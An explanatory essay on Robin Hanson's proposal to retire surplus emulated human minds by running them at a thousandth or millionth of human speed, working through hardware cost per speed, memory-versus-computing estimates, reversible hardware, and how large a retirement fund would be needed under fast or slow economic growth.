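# Slow-speed retirement as a cheap alternative to deleting emulated minds

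## The proposal and the society it assumes

Slow-speed retirement is a proposal for what to do with emulated human minds once they stop working. An emulated mind is a computer model of a particular person's brain, good enough to behave as that person would. Someone has to pay for the hardware it runs on, so a mind that no longer earns anything is an obvious candidate for deletion. The proposal is to slow it to a thousandth or a millionth of its old speed instead, and to keep it running on a correspondingly small share of hardware for as long as the money and the surrounding society last. The best-known version appears in the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), as a small part of a long forecast of an economy in which such minds, which Hanson calls "ems", do most of the work.

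### Minds that can be copied, paused and slowed

To make an em, technicians would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model that processes signals the same way. In an earlier essay, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who understands the language can do without understanding how the program works. Likewise, the modelers would need a good account of each small unit of the brain, such as a synapse or a cell, but no theory of how the units together produce a mind. The model would have the person's memories, skills and temperament. Hanson conceded that some people will doubt that it feels anything, and in the book he largely leaves that question to others.

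Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or come close. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would not qualify, since it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, and the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original roundworm project to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But no method has recorded individual electrical spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and most models still leave out the chemical signals that adjust how neurons behave. A fly has about 140,000 neurons and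 a human about 86 billion, according to the report's website. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away". The institute, a neuroscience research center in Seattle, has worked with Japanese partners on a detailed simulation of a whole mouse cortex at rest, which it describes in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*.

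If emulation works, an em is a file plus a running computation, and most of what is strange about Hanson's society follows from this. An operator can copy the em's state into a second machine, creating two ems with the same past who diverge as their experiences differ. An operator can also stop the computation, store the state and resume it later, and the em would notice only that the world had changed.

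An em's speed is also adjustable. Brains do much of their work in parallel, so an em runs faster with more processors and slower with fewer. Hanson's typical working em runs at 1,000 times human speed, and he calls it a kilo-em. He calls an em at a thousandth of human speed a milli-em, and on the same pattern, a micro-em runs at a millionth. Subjective time is time as the em lives it, and calendar time is time as outside clocks measure it. A kilo-em lives through almost three subjective years in one calendar day, while a milli-em takes almost three calendar years to live through one subjective day.

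Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulated mind is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times human speed down to about a millionth of human speed. Slow retirement depends on this relationship, which breaks down below a certain speed, here called the base speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that below this point, the memory that holds the mind starts to cost more than the computing.

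### How a mind becomes surplus

Most ems in Hanson's scenario are temporary. An em makes a copy of itself, which Hanson calls a spur, to do a task. After that, the spur has no job, because the original has carried on with its own life. Many of these tasks take about a subjective hour, and a spur that starts at the beginning of the workday is finished by the end of it.

Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. Much of the saving probably comes from not paying for rest, because an em who works 12 hours of each subjective day also needs hardware for the other 12, while a spur needs it only for the task. The drawback is that the original gets the finished work without the learning that comes from doing it.

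Some spurs are made so that nobody will remember what they know. For example, an em may want to persuade another em without revealing a secret. Each makes a spur, and the two spurs talk in a sealed environment that outputs only a yes or no. The second em learns whether it would have agreed, but not why. Spurs do similar work in auditing, counseling and police searches. Retiring one of these spurs is harder than retiring an ordinary one because it still knows the secret. It would need isolation as well as hardware for as long as the secret mattered.

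The longer-lived ems become surplus as they age. Hanson argues that brains, like other complex adaptive systems, grow inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so within "a subjective few centuries" an em can no longer compete with younger ones. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he put the limit at roughly one subjective century. A kilo-em experiences a century in about five weeks of calendar time. In many trades, whole teams would be copied together and retire together.

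The evidence for this decline is thin. It consists of an analogy with other complex systems and the experience of human workers, in whom the effects of long experience are hard to separate from those of physical aging. No one has observed a mind with two hundred years of memories in a brain that does not deteriorate. The 1994 essay was even vaguer, suggesting that after "a few hundred or thousand years" uploads (Hanson's word at the time) might go crazy in some unknown way or simply learn less and less. If the true figure were ten thousand years, far fewer career workers would need to retire within the period Hanson describes, though there would be just as many spurs.

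Some decline would be enough for an aging em to lose its job, however. An employer who wants its skills can instead start a fresh copy from an archive the em made when it was younger and already trained.

### Why an idle mind cannot stay at working speed

A human who retires today lives on savings, a pension or help from relatives, at about the same speed as before. Most ems could not retire this way. Hanson explained why in 1994 with an argument about wages, using the example of an uploaded contract lawyer.

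The lawyer doesn't care whether there are more people like her. If someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees as long as she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. In practice, this means that the copy's wages, plus the return on any money it starts with, cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, she will agree even if the copy has to start in debt for its hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes the wage down, until it reaches the lowest that any capable upload lawyer will accept. Lawyers who hold out for more lose their work to copies of lawyers who accept less. A handful of willing uploads is enough for this to happen, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up.

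Hanson argues that only a few talented people need to agree to live this way, because selection favors those who do. They multiply while the rest do not, and lenders seek out candidates with modest demands because they are the most likely to repay. A government could in principle block this process by restricting copying, but the restriction would have to hold everywhere, and Hanson thinks that would take very intrusive surveillance.

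By 2016 he had estimated that almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities once about a thousand people had been scanned, their ems competed for jobs, and about a thousand useful adjustments to the emulated mind were available. A year of idleness at working speed would therefore use up at least a quarter of a year's wage. An em would need a long, frugal career to pay for a few subjective decades of this, and an hour-old spur has not had one.

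People in this position need not suffer hunger, sickness or physical exhaustion, and they live in comfortable virtual surroundings, so "poor" may be the wrong word for them. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor suggested that one could just as reasonably call them rich, but with high living expenses. That description is more useful for thinking about retirement, because slowing down cuts those expenses.

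All this assumes that a copy of a human mind is worth hiring. Hanson assumed that when ems arrive, other kinds of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human ability. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said he had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in 20 years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 percent of the way to human level, which implies another two to four centuries. The host, Jim Rutt, expected other AI software to reach human level before ems arrived, and saw little point in ems if it did. Hanson replied that if ems are best at a substantial share of tasks, his scenario holds for those tasks.

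AI has since moved much faster than those researchers expected, and human emulation is still decades off, so the order of arrival that Hanson assumed now looks unlikely. This affects who would need slow running, but not how it would be engineered. If ems arrived in an economy where software already did nearly every job better, young ems would be surplus too, and would have had no wages to save from. Hanson was fairly modest about the forecast as a whole. In a line quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and for at least 10% without that condition.

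### Four fates

Four things can happen to an em without work. One is ending it, which means stopping the copy for good and keeping no record from which anyone could restart it. How much is lost depends on which other copies exist. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, quotes a passage in which Hanson compares erasing every copy of a trained em to erasing the last copy of a valuable piece of software, but considers deleting one copy made a few hours ago "a rather small loss". The reviewer questions this, asking "Really?"

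Archiving a mind keeps its file but stops the computation. Hanson estimates that storage is cheap enough for ems to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. An archived mind experiences nothing unless somebody later pays to run it, so an archive that is never run makes no difference to the mind stored in it.

A few ems with enough capital would carry on at full speed, and the rest could run slowly. Hanson discusses this option in the section "Retirement" of the book's eleventh chapter, "Farewells". He says that an em too inflexible to compete must either end or retire, and that retiring means living on indefinitely at a much lower speed. Spurs have the same choice when they finish their task. He describes slow retirement as "very cheap", and the review in Reason adds that investment income would cover the small running cost.

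Slow retirement is "very cheap" only compared with running at working speed. Deleting an em costs nothing afterwards and archiving one costs only storage, so slow running is always more expensive than either, and it will happen only where the em or somebody else wants the life to continue. "Indefinitely" is also qualified, because Hanson expects a slow retiree to live only as long as em civilization stays stable, and he expects the em era to last a year or two of calendar time.

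He also compares retirees to ghosts, because they still exist but live too slowly to take much part in what working ems are doing. In the shared virtual spaces where ems meet, the default view leaves retirees out, though anyone can ask to see them.

### From eviction to retirement

The 1994 essay does not include slow retirement. A copy that doesn't earn enough to support itself has to be "evicted" from its brain and body. Hanson suggests that if the copy has left a backup, some ems would see this as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party, and that evolution would favor those ems.

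Yet the essay already contains nearly everything the later idea needs. Hanson writes that uploads can run at different speeds and that their minds may wear out. He also writes that interest rates rise as the economy speeds up, which gives slower individuals more reason to save than to spend, and that people who upload themselves and resist copying can live on their investments and become "effectively immortal". He had in mind people who owned wealth before the transition, and did not yet apply the same reasoning to workers whose money had run out.

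In November 2008 he returned to the subject in a blog post, *When Life is Cheap, Death is Cheap*, and he later reused its title almost word for word as a line in the book. By 2016 he treated both ending and retirement at low speed as normal ways for a career to finish, and such retirement as possible for a spur too. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, adopted the idea in 2021 in an imagined dialogue about temporary copies.

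## How running cost depends on speed

Slowing an em down reduces the processing power it needs but not the storage, because it keeps all its memories. How much a retiree saves therefore depends on whether processing or storage costs more.

### The hourly bill

Suppose that holding a mind in memory costs m dollars per calendar hour, and that computing its thoughts at human speed costs p dollars per calendar hour. Each figure includes the energy, cooling and space that the hardware takes up. If the mind runs at s times human speed, one calendar hour costs

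m + p·s

Computing cost is proportional to speed because brains are so parallel, and it stays proportional up to very high speeds because neurons are slow compared with electronics. In *Scales*, a chapter of his book, Hanson notes that a neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch about 10 billion times faster. If a program could compute whether a neuron fires in 10,000 switching cycles, an em could run about a million times faster than a human. An operator who wants a slower em can have each processor simulate more neurons. Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost is still proportional to speed the "top cheap" speed. Beyond it, a 1 percent gain in speed adds more than 1 percent to the cost.

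Cost may start to rise faster than speed at a lower speed than Hanson thinks. Chips use more energy per step when they run faster, and splitting a job among many processors adds some coordination time. If these effects are large, a kilo-em costs more than 1,000 times as much to run as an em at human speed. Employers would then pay more for fast ems, but retirement would look even cheaper by comparison, because a slow em largely avoids both problems.

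Base speed is the speed at which computing (p·s) and memory (m) cost the same, so it equals m/p. Well above that speed, memory is a small part of the bill, and an em that slows down tenfold cuts its bill about tenfold. Well below it, the em pays roughly m however slowly it thinks. At base speed, the bill is 2m. An em that slows down tenfold from there pays 1.1m, which is 45 percent less, but has 90 percent less experience in the same period.

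A retired milli-em costs m + 0.001p an hour to run, and a working kilo-em costs m + 1,000p. As long as m is much smaller than 0.001p, the milli-em costs about a millionth as much as the kilo-em. The processors that ran one kilo-em could run a million milli-ems, each getting a millionth of the machine's time. But the milli-ems would need a million times as much memory in total, so the cost of memory, m, eventually matters.

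### The price of a lived hour

An em at speed s lives through s subjective hours in each calendar hour. Dividing the hourly bill by s gives the cost of one subjective hour:

p + m/s

The computing part, p, no longer depends on speed, because a thought takes the same number of calculations whether the em finishes it in a millisecond or a month. The memory part, m/s, grows as the em slows down, because each lived hour takes longer and the em pays rent on its memory the whole time. So slowing down always makes a calendar year cheaper but a lived hour more expensive. Below base speed, each lived hour costs more than twice what it costs a working em.

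The table below assumes a base speed of one ten-billionth of human speed (10⁻¹⁰) and counts the cost of computing one hour at human speed as 1.

| Speed (human = 1) | Calendar time per subjective day | Cost of a calendar hour | Cost of a subjective hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 day | 1 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 2.7 years | 1/1,000 | 1 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 1/1,000,000 | 1.0001 |
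| 10⁻¹⁰ | 27 million years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 270 million years | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 11 |

Suppose an em has saved enough to run for one subjective month. As a kilo-em, it would spend the money in 43 minutes of calendar time. As a milli-em, it could make the money last 82 years, but it would still experience only a month. It could experience more than that only if its money went further during those 82 years, for example because its savings earned interest or hardware prices fell.

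### The 2015 estimate of base speed

While finishing his book in July 2015, Hanson wanted to know how slowly the slowest ems would run. He asked Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, for rough figures on the brain's memory and computing capacity.

According to AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware*, the brain probably stores 10 to 100 terabytes of data, and disk space cost about $30 per terabyte in 2015. If disks last five years, storage comes to between $0.007 and $0.07 an hour, or roughly $60 to $600 a year. On these figures, an em would have to pay at least that much however slowly it ran. Computing was much harder to price. The paper found estimates of the brain's computing power ranging from about 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second), which at 2015 prices cost from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour.

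*The Ghosts Of Em* (Hanson, 2015) used Grace's figures to put base speed between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁶ of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10⁻¹⁰. Hanson didn't show the division, but it is easy to reconstruct. The philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for brain emulation in 2008, after a workshop on the subject. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports that the workshop's participants thought three levels of detail most plausible for an emulation. These levels reproduce Hanson's range.

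| What the model tracks | FLOPS | Computing cost per hour (2015) | Base speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When each neuron fires | 10¹⁸ | $70,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | $700 million | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Each neuron's chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | $700 billion | 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ |

A more detailed model needs more computing, which makes memory cheaper relative to computing and lowers base speed. The estimate applies to the em era only if the prices of computing and storage keep falling at similar rates, as Grace assumed they would.

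In a post for AI Impacts, Grace illustrated these speeds by imagining someone who had been running at them since the universe began, about 13.8 billion years ago. She wrote that this person would have experienced between an hour and a thousand years, or about a year at the middle speed. The hour and the year are right, but at 10⁻⁶ the answer is about 14,000 years. She also wrote that even if the em economy lasted a thousand years, an em this slow would jump immediately into whatever came next. It would experience about three seconds of that economy at the middle speed, and nearly nine hours at 10⁻⁶. Slowing below base speed saves little money, but a retiree who wanted to see anything of the em era would have to run far above it.

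### What such a wide range is good for

Some readers of Hanson's blog thought the estimate too vague to use. They argued that guesses with a margin of error of a million are closer to philosophy than to engineering. (The range actually spans a factor of 100 million.) Hanson replied by asking whether they thought there was nothing between high accuracy and no accuracy.

A rough estimate can settle some questions but not others. Hanson's is close to useless for finding the slowest speed worth paying for, but much better for working out what a milli-em costs. Anywhere in his range, a milli-em costs a millionth as much as a kilo-em, give or take 0.1 percent. The cost of a micro-em depends more on where in the range the true value falls, since at the top of the range memory would make up half of that cost.

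The range also means that an em could run out of money gradually. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson writes that an em whose career and investments go badly has "a very long hill to slide down" before erasure is the only option left. With the middle estimate, a kilo-em could cut its costs tenfold about 13 times before reaching that point.

A base speed above the top of the range would be a more serious problem, because a milli-em might then run slower than the base speed. The memory figure could easily be too low, which would make the base speed higher. AI Impacts (2015) took its 10 to 100 terabytes from a journalist's account of what neuroscientists generally believe, and that account assumes that each connection between neurons stores about one byte. At one byte each, AI Impacts' own count of connections would give 180 to 320 terabytes. Researchers at the Salk Institute later estimated about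 1,000 terabytes, as reported in Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*. That would move the top of Hanson's range up to 10⁻⁵. The bottom of the range is probably too low as well, because a model that tracks a neuron's chemistry would presumably have to store more than one byte per connection.

The computing figure could be too high. Zanichelli and colleagues call hardware needs "radically uncertain" and note that estimates in the 2008 roadmap ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOPS. At 10¹⁵, computing would have cost $70 an hour in 2015, and base speed would be between 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 of human speed. Grace (2015) also considered an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that works out at about 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS. That would put base speed between about 1/300 and 1/30, well above the speed of a milli-em.

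Low figures like Moravec's may not apply to ems, however. For example, in a report for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to do any task that a human brain can do. By modeling how neurons signal and learn, he arrived at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS. But an em also has to keep a particular person's memories and temperament, which probably requires simulating the brain in more detail.

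Arithmetic may also be the wrong measure of a brain's computing, since much of what a brain does is pass signals around. AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) includes a comparison based on how fast a computer can move information between its parts. By that measure, storage was between a twenty-millionth and a seventy-thousandth of the cost of computing. Even at the upper figure, which is about 14 times the top of Hanson's range, a milli-em would run at about 70 times base speed.

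Even with Moravec's figure, most of the saving would remain. If base speed were 1/30 of human speed, a milli-em would cost about 1/30,000 as much per calendar year as a kilo-em, rather than a millionth. But each lived hour would cost about 30 times as much as it does at working speed, so an em that mainly wanted as much life as possible for its money would do better to run faster for a shorter time.

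### Running in bursts

An em can have a low average speed without ever thinking slowly. Its operator keeps it on disk and periodically runs it on ordinary hardware for a short burst, saving its state afterward. A retiree that runs for one hour at human speed every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks, is a milli-em on average. Hardware built for kilo-ems would run that subjective hour in 3.6 seconds.

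Computing costs the same whether an em runs continuously or in bursts, because the cost depends on how many hours the em lives, not on when it lives them. Memory can cost much less for an em that runs in bursts, because its state needs to be in working memory only during each burst and can be kept on disk the rest of the time. An em that runs continuously generally needs its state in working memory, where processors can reach it quickly, and working memory costs far more per byte than disk.

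Suppose that disk space for a mind costs d per calendar hour, that loading and saving the mind costs L each time, and that it runs n times per calendar hour (for one burst every six weeks, n is 1/1,000). Its bill is then about

d + p·s + n·L

where s is now its average speed. If m is the cost of keeping the same mind in working memory all the time, bursts are cheaper whenever n·L is less than m − d.

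Loading and saving are probably cheap enough for this. Hanson's estimate that ems can afford an archive copy every five subjective minutes implies that a save costs no more than a few minutes of thinking. If saving and loading each cost as much as five minutes of thinking, they would add a sixth to the computing bill for bursts of one subjective hour, and less for longer bursts. A spur might also need less disk space. After an hour of life, most of its state would presumably still match an archive copy of the original, so the operator might need to store only the differences.

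The 2015 AI Impacts estimate uses the price of disk rather than working memory, so it fits an em that runs in bursts better than one that runs constantly. If working memory cost 100 times as much per byte as disk, the base speed for constant running would be 100 times higher, up to 10⁻⁴ on Hanson's range. A milli-em would still be faster than that, but a micro-em would be far slower and much cheaper to run in bursts.

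The two kinds of retirement would also feel different. To a constant milli-em, a minute of speech from someone at human speed would go by in 0.06 subjective seconds. An em that runs in bursts could hold a normal conversation with the same person, and then find that six weeks had passed. It could also wait until hardware is cheap to rent. But between bursts it is just an archived mind that somebody has to restart. If the operator loses interest, the em's life stops even if nobody deletes it.

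### Hardware that wastes less energy when it runs slowly

So far, p has been the same for fast and slow ems. It might differ on one kind of hardware, because that hardware uses less energy per step when it runs slowly.

Ordinary computers discard information as they work. A machine that adds 2 and 2 keeps the 4 but not the numbers that produced it. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that any computer must give off a certain minimum of heat for each bit it deletes. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer can avoid this by running a calculation forward, copying out the result, and then running the calculation backward to clear its memory without deleting anything. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts this history and reports that Hannah Earley calculated in 2022 how much heat such "reversible" computers must still give off. The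 slower they run, the less heat they emit. Earley has since co-founded a company to commercialize reversible chips.

Hanson (1992) explained in *Reversible Agents* that the energy a reversible computer loses to friction in each step is inversely proportional to the time allowed for the step. A step that takes twice as long wastes half as much energy.

A retired mind may have plenty of time to run slowly, but its hardware still costs rent, and a step that takes twice as long costs twice as much in rent. In *Novel Reversible Devices and Systems Implications*, Frank, Shukla and colleagues (2020) count both the energy each operation uses and the share of the device's manufacturing cost for the time the operation takes. They point out that cutting energy alone brings diminishing returns.

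Putting their sum together with Hanson's rule about friction gives the cost of one step as

k/t + r·t

where t is the time the step takes, r is the rent on the device per unit of time, and k is a constant that covers the price of energy and the friction in the device. At small t the energy is expensive, and at large t the rent is. The total is lowest at t = √(k/r), where the two are equal. Hanson reaches the same balance in his book, where ems on reversible hardware spend about as much on renting it as on energy and cooling.

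The cheapest t depends on the prices of energy and hardware, not on the em's speed. A retired em should therefore run its devices at the same pace as a working em but use fewer of them. If a retiree kept all its old hardware and ran every device 1,000 times more slowly, its energy bill would nearly vanish but its hardware rent would stay the same, so it would save only half of its computing bill. If it instead gave up 999 of every 1,000 devices and ran the rest at the usual pace, it would save 99.9 percent.

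So reversible hardware could lower p, perhaps by a lot, but for workers and retirees alike. The same is true of an em that runs in bursts, as long as the devices keep to their cheapest pace during the burst. An exception would be hardware that nobody else wants to rent, such as old machines with spare capacity. With r close to zero, running them very slowly would make sense, and few customers other than retirees could tolerate that.

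Frank and colleagues also discuss whether energy losses could fall faster than in proportion to speed. Some quantum systems behave this way, though it is unclear whether a complete computer could. Even then, each step would cost at least the rent on its device for the time the step takes, so slowing the devices down would stop saving money at some point.

Hanson's 1992 paper describes a further use of energy that slow minds would find harder to avoid. A reversible computer clears its memory by undoing what it did, and to undo an observation it must check the same thing again and find it unchanged. Hanson imagines a robot exploring a maze whose walls sometimes move. If the robot retraces its steps before anything moves, it can undo its record of the path without using energy. If a wall has moved, the record no longer matches the maze, and erasing it takes energy. Hanson suspected that erasing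 such outdated records would be the largest use of energy for any reversible mind that takes an interest in its surroundings.

The slower the mind, the more the world changes before the mind can undo an observation. A constant milli-em watching kilo-ems at work would see almost everything change before it had finished looking. At worst, it would lose the energy saving on whatever it noticed and do no worse than an ordinary computer, which spends energy erasing everything. Messages are easier to undo than observations, because the sender can keep a copy and take the message back later if both sides keep to roughly the same schedule. Retirees who mostly talked to each other, in a virtual world that ran at their own pace, could keep most of the saving.

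## Who pays, and how large a sum is needed

A slow retiree costs very little per hour to run, but the cost continues indefinitely and the retiree no longer earns a wage. Hanson expects investment income to cover it. Somebody therefore has to set money aside at the start, and the amount needed depends on the running cost and the rate of return.

### A fund that never runs out

Suppose that a retiree costs c dollars per calendar hour to run, including energy, cooling and space, and that this rent grows at a rate g. Savings earn a return i. A fund of W dollars earns i·W in an hour, and the retiree spends c of it. For the fund to last forever, what remains has to make it grow as fast as the rent does:

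i·W − c = g·W

Rearranging gives the size of the fund:

W = c/(i − g)

If savings earn 5 percent a year and rents stay the same (g is zero), a retiree who costs $1 a year needs a fund of $20. If rents rise by 4 percent a year, the same retiree needs $100. If rents fall, g is negative and less than $20 is enough.

If rents rise by the full 5 percent, no fund is big enough to last indefinitely. Interest just keeps up with the rent increases, so $20 pays for only 20 years of running. If rents rise faster, the money runs out sooner.

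### The price of retirement in Hanson's economy

The following calculation uses Hanson's assumptions but is not his own. In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, he suggests that the em economy might double about every month, compared with about every 15 years today. The calculation also assumes that savings grow as fast as the economy and that hardware rents stay constant. Both of these assumptions probably make retirement look a little too expensive. Investors usually spend some of what they earn, so returns tend to be higher than growth. And in the chapter *Variations*, Hanson expects the cost of computing hardware to fall exponentially during the em era.

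A fund that doubles every month grows by about 0.095 percent an hour. For that growth to pay a retiree's running costs indefinitely, the fund must hold about 1,054 times the hourly bill, or 44 days of costs.

A milli-em experiences 1.05 subjective hours in 44 days. Since a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed well above base speed, retiring forever as a milli-em costs as much as running a kilo-em for 1.05 subjective hours. Retiring as a micro-em costs a thousandth of that, or less than four subjective seconds of a kilo-em's time. (If base speed is at the top of Hanson's range, memory doubles the micro-em's figure.)

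For an em at the end of its career, these sums are trivial. A century is about 877,000 hours, so a milli-em's retirement costs around a millionth of what it cost to run the em during its working life. If the em saved an amount equal to 1 percent of its running costs throughout its career, it could afford to retire at about 13 times human speed, which is slow only compared with its former colleagues.

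Retiring a spur that works for one hour as a milli-em slightly more than doubles its cost, while retiring it as a micro-em adds about 0.1 percent. Limiting the retirement to one year would save only 1/4,096 of the retirement fund, because the money set aside for later years would double 12 times during that year.

### If the economy grows more slowly

Monthly doubling is one of the book's most disputed numbers. In a 2016 critique for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan called it Hanson's "single craziest claim".

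Hanson bases his estimate of the economy's doubling time partly on manufacturing. Some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If they could make the other half as quickly, they could copy themselves in a week, and if the other half took ten times as long, they would need about five weeks. He also extrapolates from history. If the next era speeds up growth by about as much as farming and industry did, the economy would double in between a week and a month.

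Caplan replied that real economies have hundreds of bottlenecks. Zoning rules alone could prevent such growth, and so could shortages of natural resources or good locations. Humans would also have to do any crucial task that ems did badly, and they would do it at human speed. He thought the historical pattern was far too weak to support such an extraordinary claim, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. At that doubled rate, the economy would double every seven and a half years.

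The table shows what retirement would cost at each of these rates, measured in subjective hours of running a working em. It assumes constant rents and leaves out memory.

| The economy doubles every | Milli-em retirement | Micro-em retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Week | 15 minutes | 0.9 seconds |
| Month | 1.05 hours | 3.8 seconds |
| 7.5 years | 95 hours | 6 minutes |
| 15 years | 190 hours | 11 minutes |

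Career ems can afford all of these. Even with 15-year doubling, a milli-em's retirement costs only as much as 190 hours of work, or about 0.02 percent of a century. An em that saved 1 percent of its running costs over that century could retire at about a twentieth of human speed. But for a spur that works for an hour, a milli-em's retirement costs 190 times as much as the work, and even a micro-em's adds 19 percent.

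Slower growth might also change how fast ems work. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson said that an em running at 1,000 times human speed lives through a subjective century while the economy doubles once. If the economy took 15 years to double, a similar career would need only about six times human speed. An em that retired at a millionth of that speed would again need a fund worth about one subjective hour. Ems in a slow economy could therefore still slow down a millionfold cheaply, but life as a milli-em would be more of a luxury.

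Falling hardware prices would help more in a slow economy than in a fast one. If savings doubled every 15 years and rents halved every five, the milli-em would need 47 hours instead of 190. If savings doubled every month, the same fall in rents would reduce the sum needed by less than 2 percent.

Fast growth doesn't have to last forever, either. If an em retires a year before growth slows from monthly doubling to 15-year doubling, its fund needs to be only about 4 percent larger than if monthly doubling had continued, because the fund will have multiplied about 4,000 times before the slowdown. An em that retires on the day growth slows needs the full 190 hours. The cost of retirement therefore depends mostly on growth in the first few months.

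### How many retirees there would be for each worker

The same costs can be seen in the number of retirees. Suppose that spurs lasting one subjective hour each take turns on the hardware that runs one kilo-em, an em at a thousand times human speed. A thousand spurs then finish every calendar hour. If they all retire and none ever ends, retirees soon far outnumber workers.

The number of working places is also growing, so most retirees are recent. With monthly doubling, there are eventually about 1.05 million retirees per working place. Each milli-em needs a millionth of a kilo-em's hardware, so the retirees together use about 1.05 times as much hardware as the workers. If all the retirees ran as micro-ems, they would use about 0.1 percent as much as the workers.

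With 15-year doubling, the ratio approaches 190 million retirees per working place. Run as milli-ems, they would use 190 times as much hardware as the workers. Reaching that ratio would take many decades, but after only a year there would be about 8.6 million retirees per working place. A society could not run all its hour-long spurs as milli-ems for long without spending most of its resources on them.

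These ratios match the size of the fund because both depend on how fast the economy grows. They would still match if hardware got cheaper. In *Variations*, Hanson writes that as hardware costs fell, the em population, weighted by speed, would grow even faster than the economy. Each worker would then have fewer retirees to support, and each retiree would need a smaller fund.

### Paying out of the copy's own wage

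The obvious person to pay is the retiree, but a spur has only an hour's wage. Hanson's estimate that wages will be within a factor of four of hardware costs leaves a lot of room. The Bayesian Investor review of Hanson's book asked whether he meant 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent, and thought he was hinting at the higher figure. The difference matters a great deal to a spur. If it puts everything it earns above its running costs into a retirement fund, it can afford these speeds:

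| Wage above running cost | Speed with monthly doubling | Speed with 15-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/105,000 of human speed | 1/19,000,000 |
| 50% | 1/2,100 | 1/380,000 |
| 300% | 1/350 | 1/63,000 |

With a 1 percent margin, a spur would experience about five minutes per calendar year under monthly doubling and less than two seconds under 15-year doubling.

Competition could shrink the margin further. A worker who rests for half of each day has to earn at least twice its hardware costs for each hour worked. A spur earning the same hourly wage would have at least one hour's running costs left over, which is almost exactly what it needs to retire as a milli-em. But customers hire spurs mainly to avoid paying for rest. If retirement uses up that saving, they might as well hire a rested worker, who would at least remember the job afterward. Milli-em retirement would use up the whole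 saving if spurs cut costs by a factor of two, and slightly more than half of it if they cut costs by a factor of three.

Some ems will not mind ending, and they can offer an hour of work for half the price of a spur that insists on retiring as a milli-em. Hanson's argument about contract lawyers applies here too, since wages fall to the lowest level that any capable worker will accept. A spur that only wants to retire as a micro-em asks for 0.1 percent more than one that doesn't mind ending, and a small difference in skill or reliability could easily make up for that.

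The relative cost of retirement also depends on how long the spur works, because each copy needs one fund however long its task takes. With monthly doubling, milli-em retirement adds 105 percent to the cost of a one-hour spur but 13 percent to the cost of an eight-hour one. An employer who had to pay for retirement would therefore make fewer spurs and give each one more to do. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson describes spurs as lasting "only a few hours"; at three hours, retirement would add about 35 percent.

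### Originals, clans and employers

The original has a better reason than anyone else to pay for a spur's retirement. It agreed to the task before it was copied, it shares all the spur's earlier memories, and it will probably want to make another spur tomorrow. That new spur will remember whether the original kept its word to this one, so paying for retirement would help the original recruit its own future copies. Karnofsky makes a similar point in *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* (Cold Takes, 2021), suggesting that a cheap, slow retirement could make people more comfortable copying themselves for temporary purposes.

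Karnofsky gives the example of a person who makes hundreds of copies to try different ways of learning a skill, and keeps only the most successful one. If each copy practiced for a subjective month, retiring the others as milli-ems would add less than 0.2 percent to the project's cost with monthly doubling, and about 25 percent with 15-year doubling. Generous retirement is easiest to afford for longer projects like this one.

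An original may not have much money, but Hanson expects ems to belong to clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. Clans would be units of finance, and they would help their members and take legal responsibility for what those members do. A clan could therefore hold the retirement fund, so a spur would not have to trust its employer to pay after the work was done, when the spur would have nothing left to bargain with. Paying into the fund before making the copy would be safer still.

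But clans compete for work, and a clan whose members care what happens to their spurs will charge more than one whose members don't. Caplan suspects the winners will be copies of the most robot-like humans, "humble workaholics" who serve their employers without complaint. Such ems might not ask for retirement. Hanson expects successful ems to have recognizably human personalities, so he has more reason than Caplan to think some will want it.

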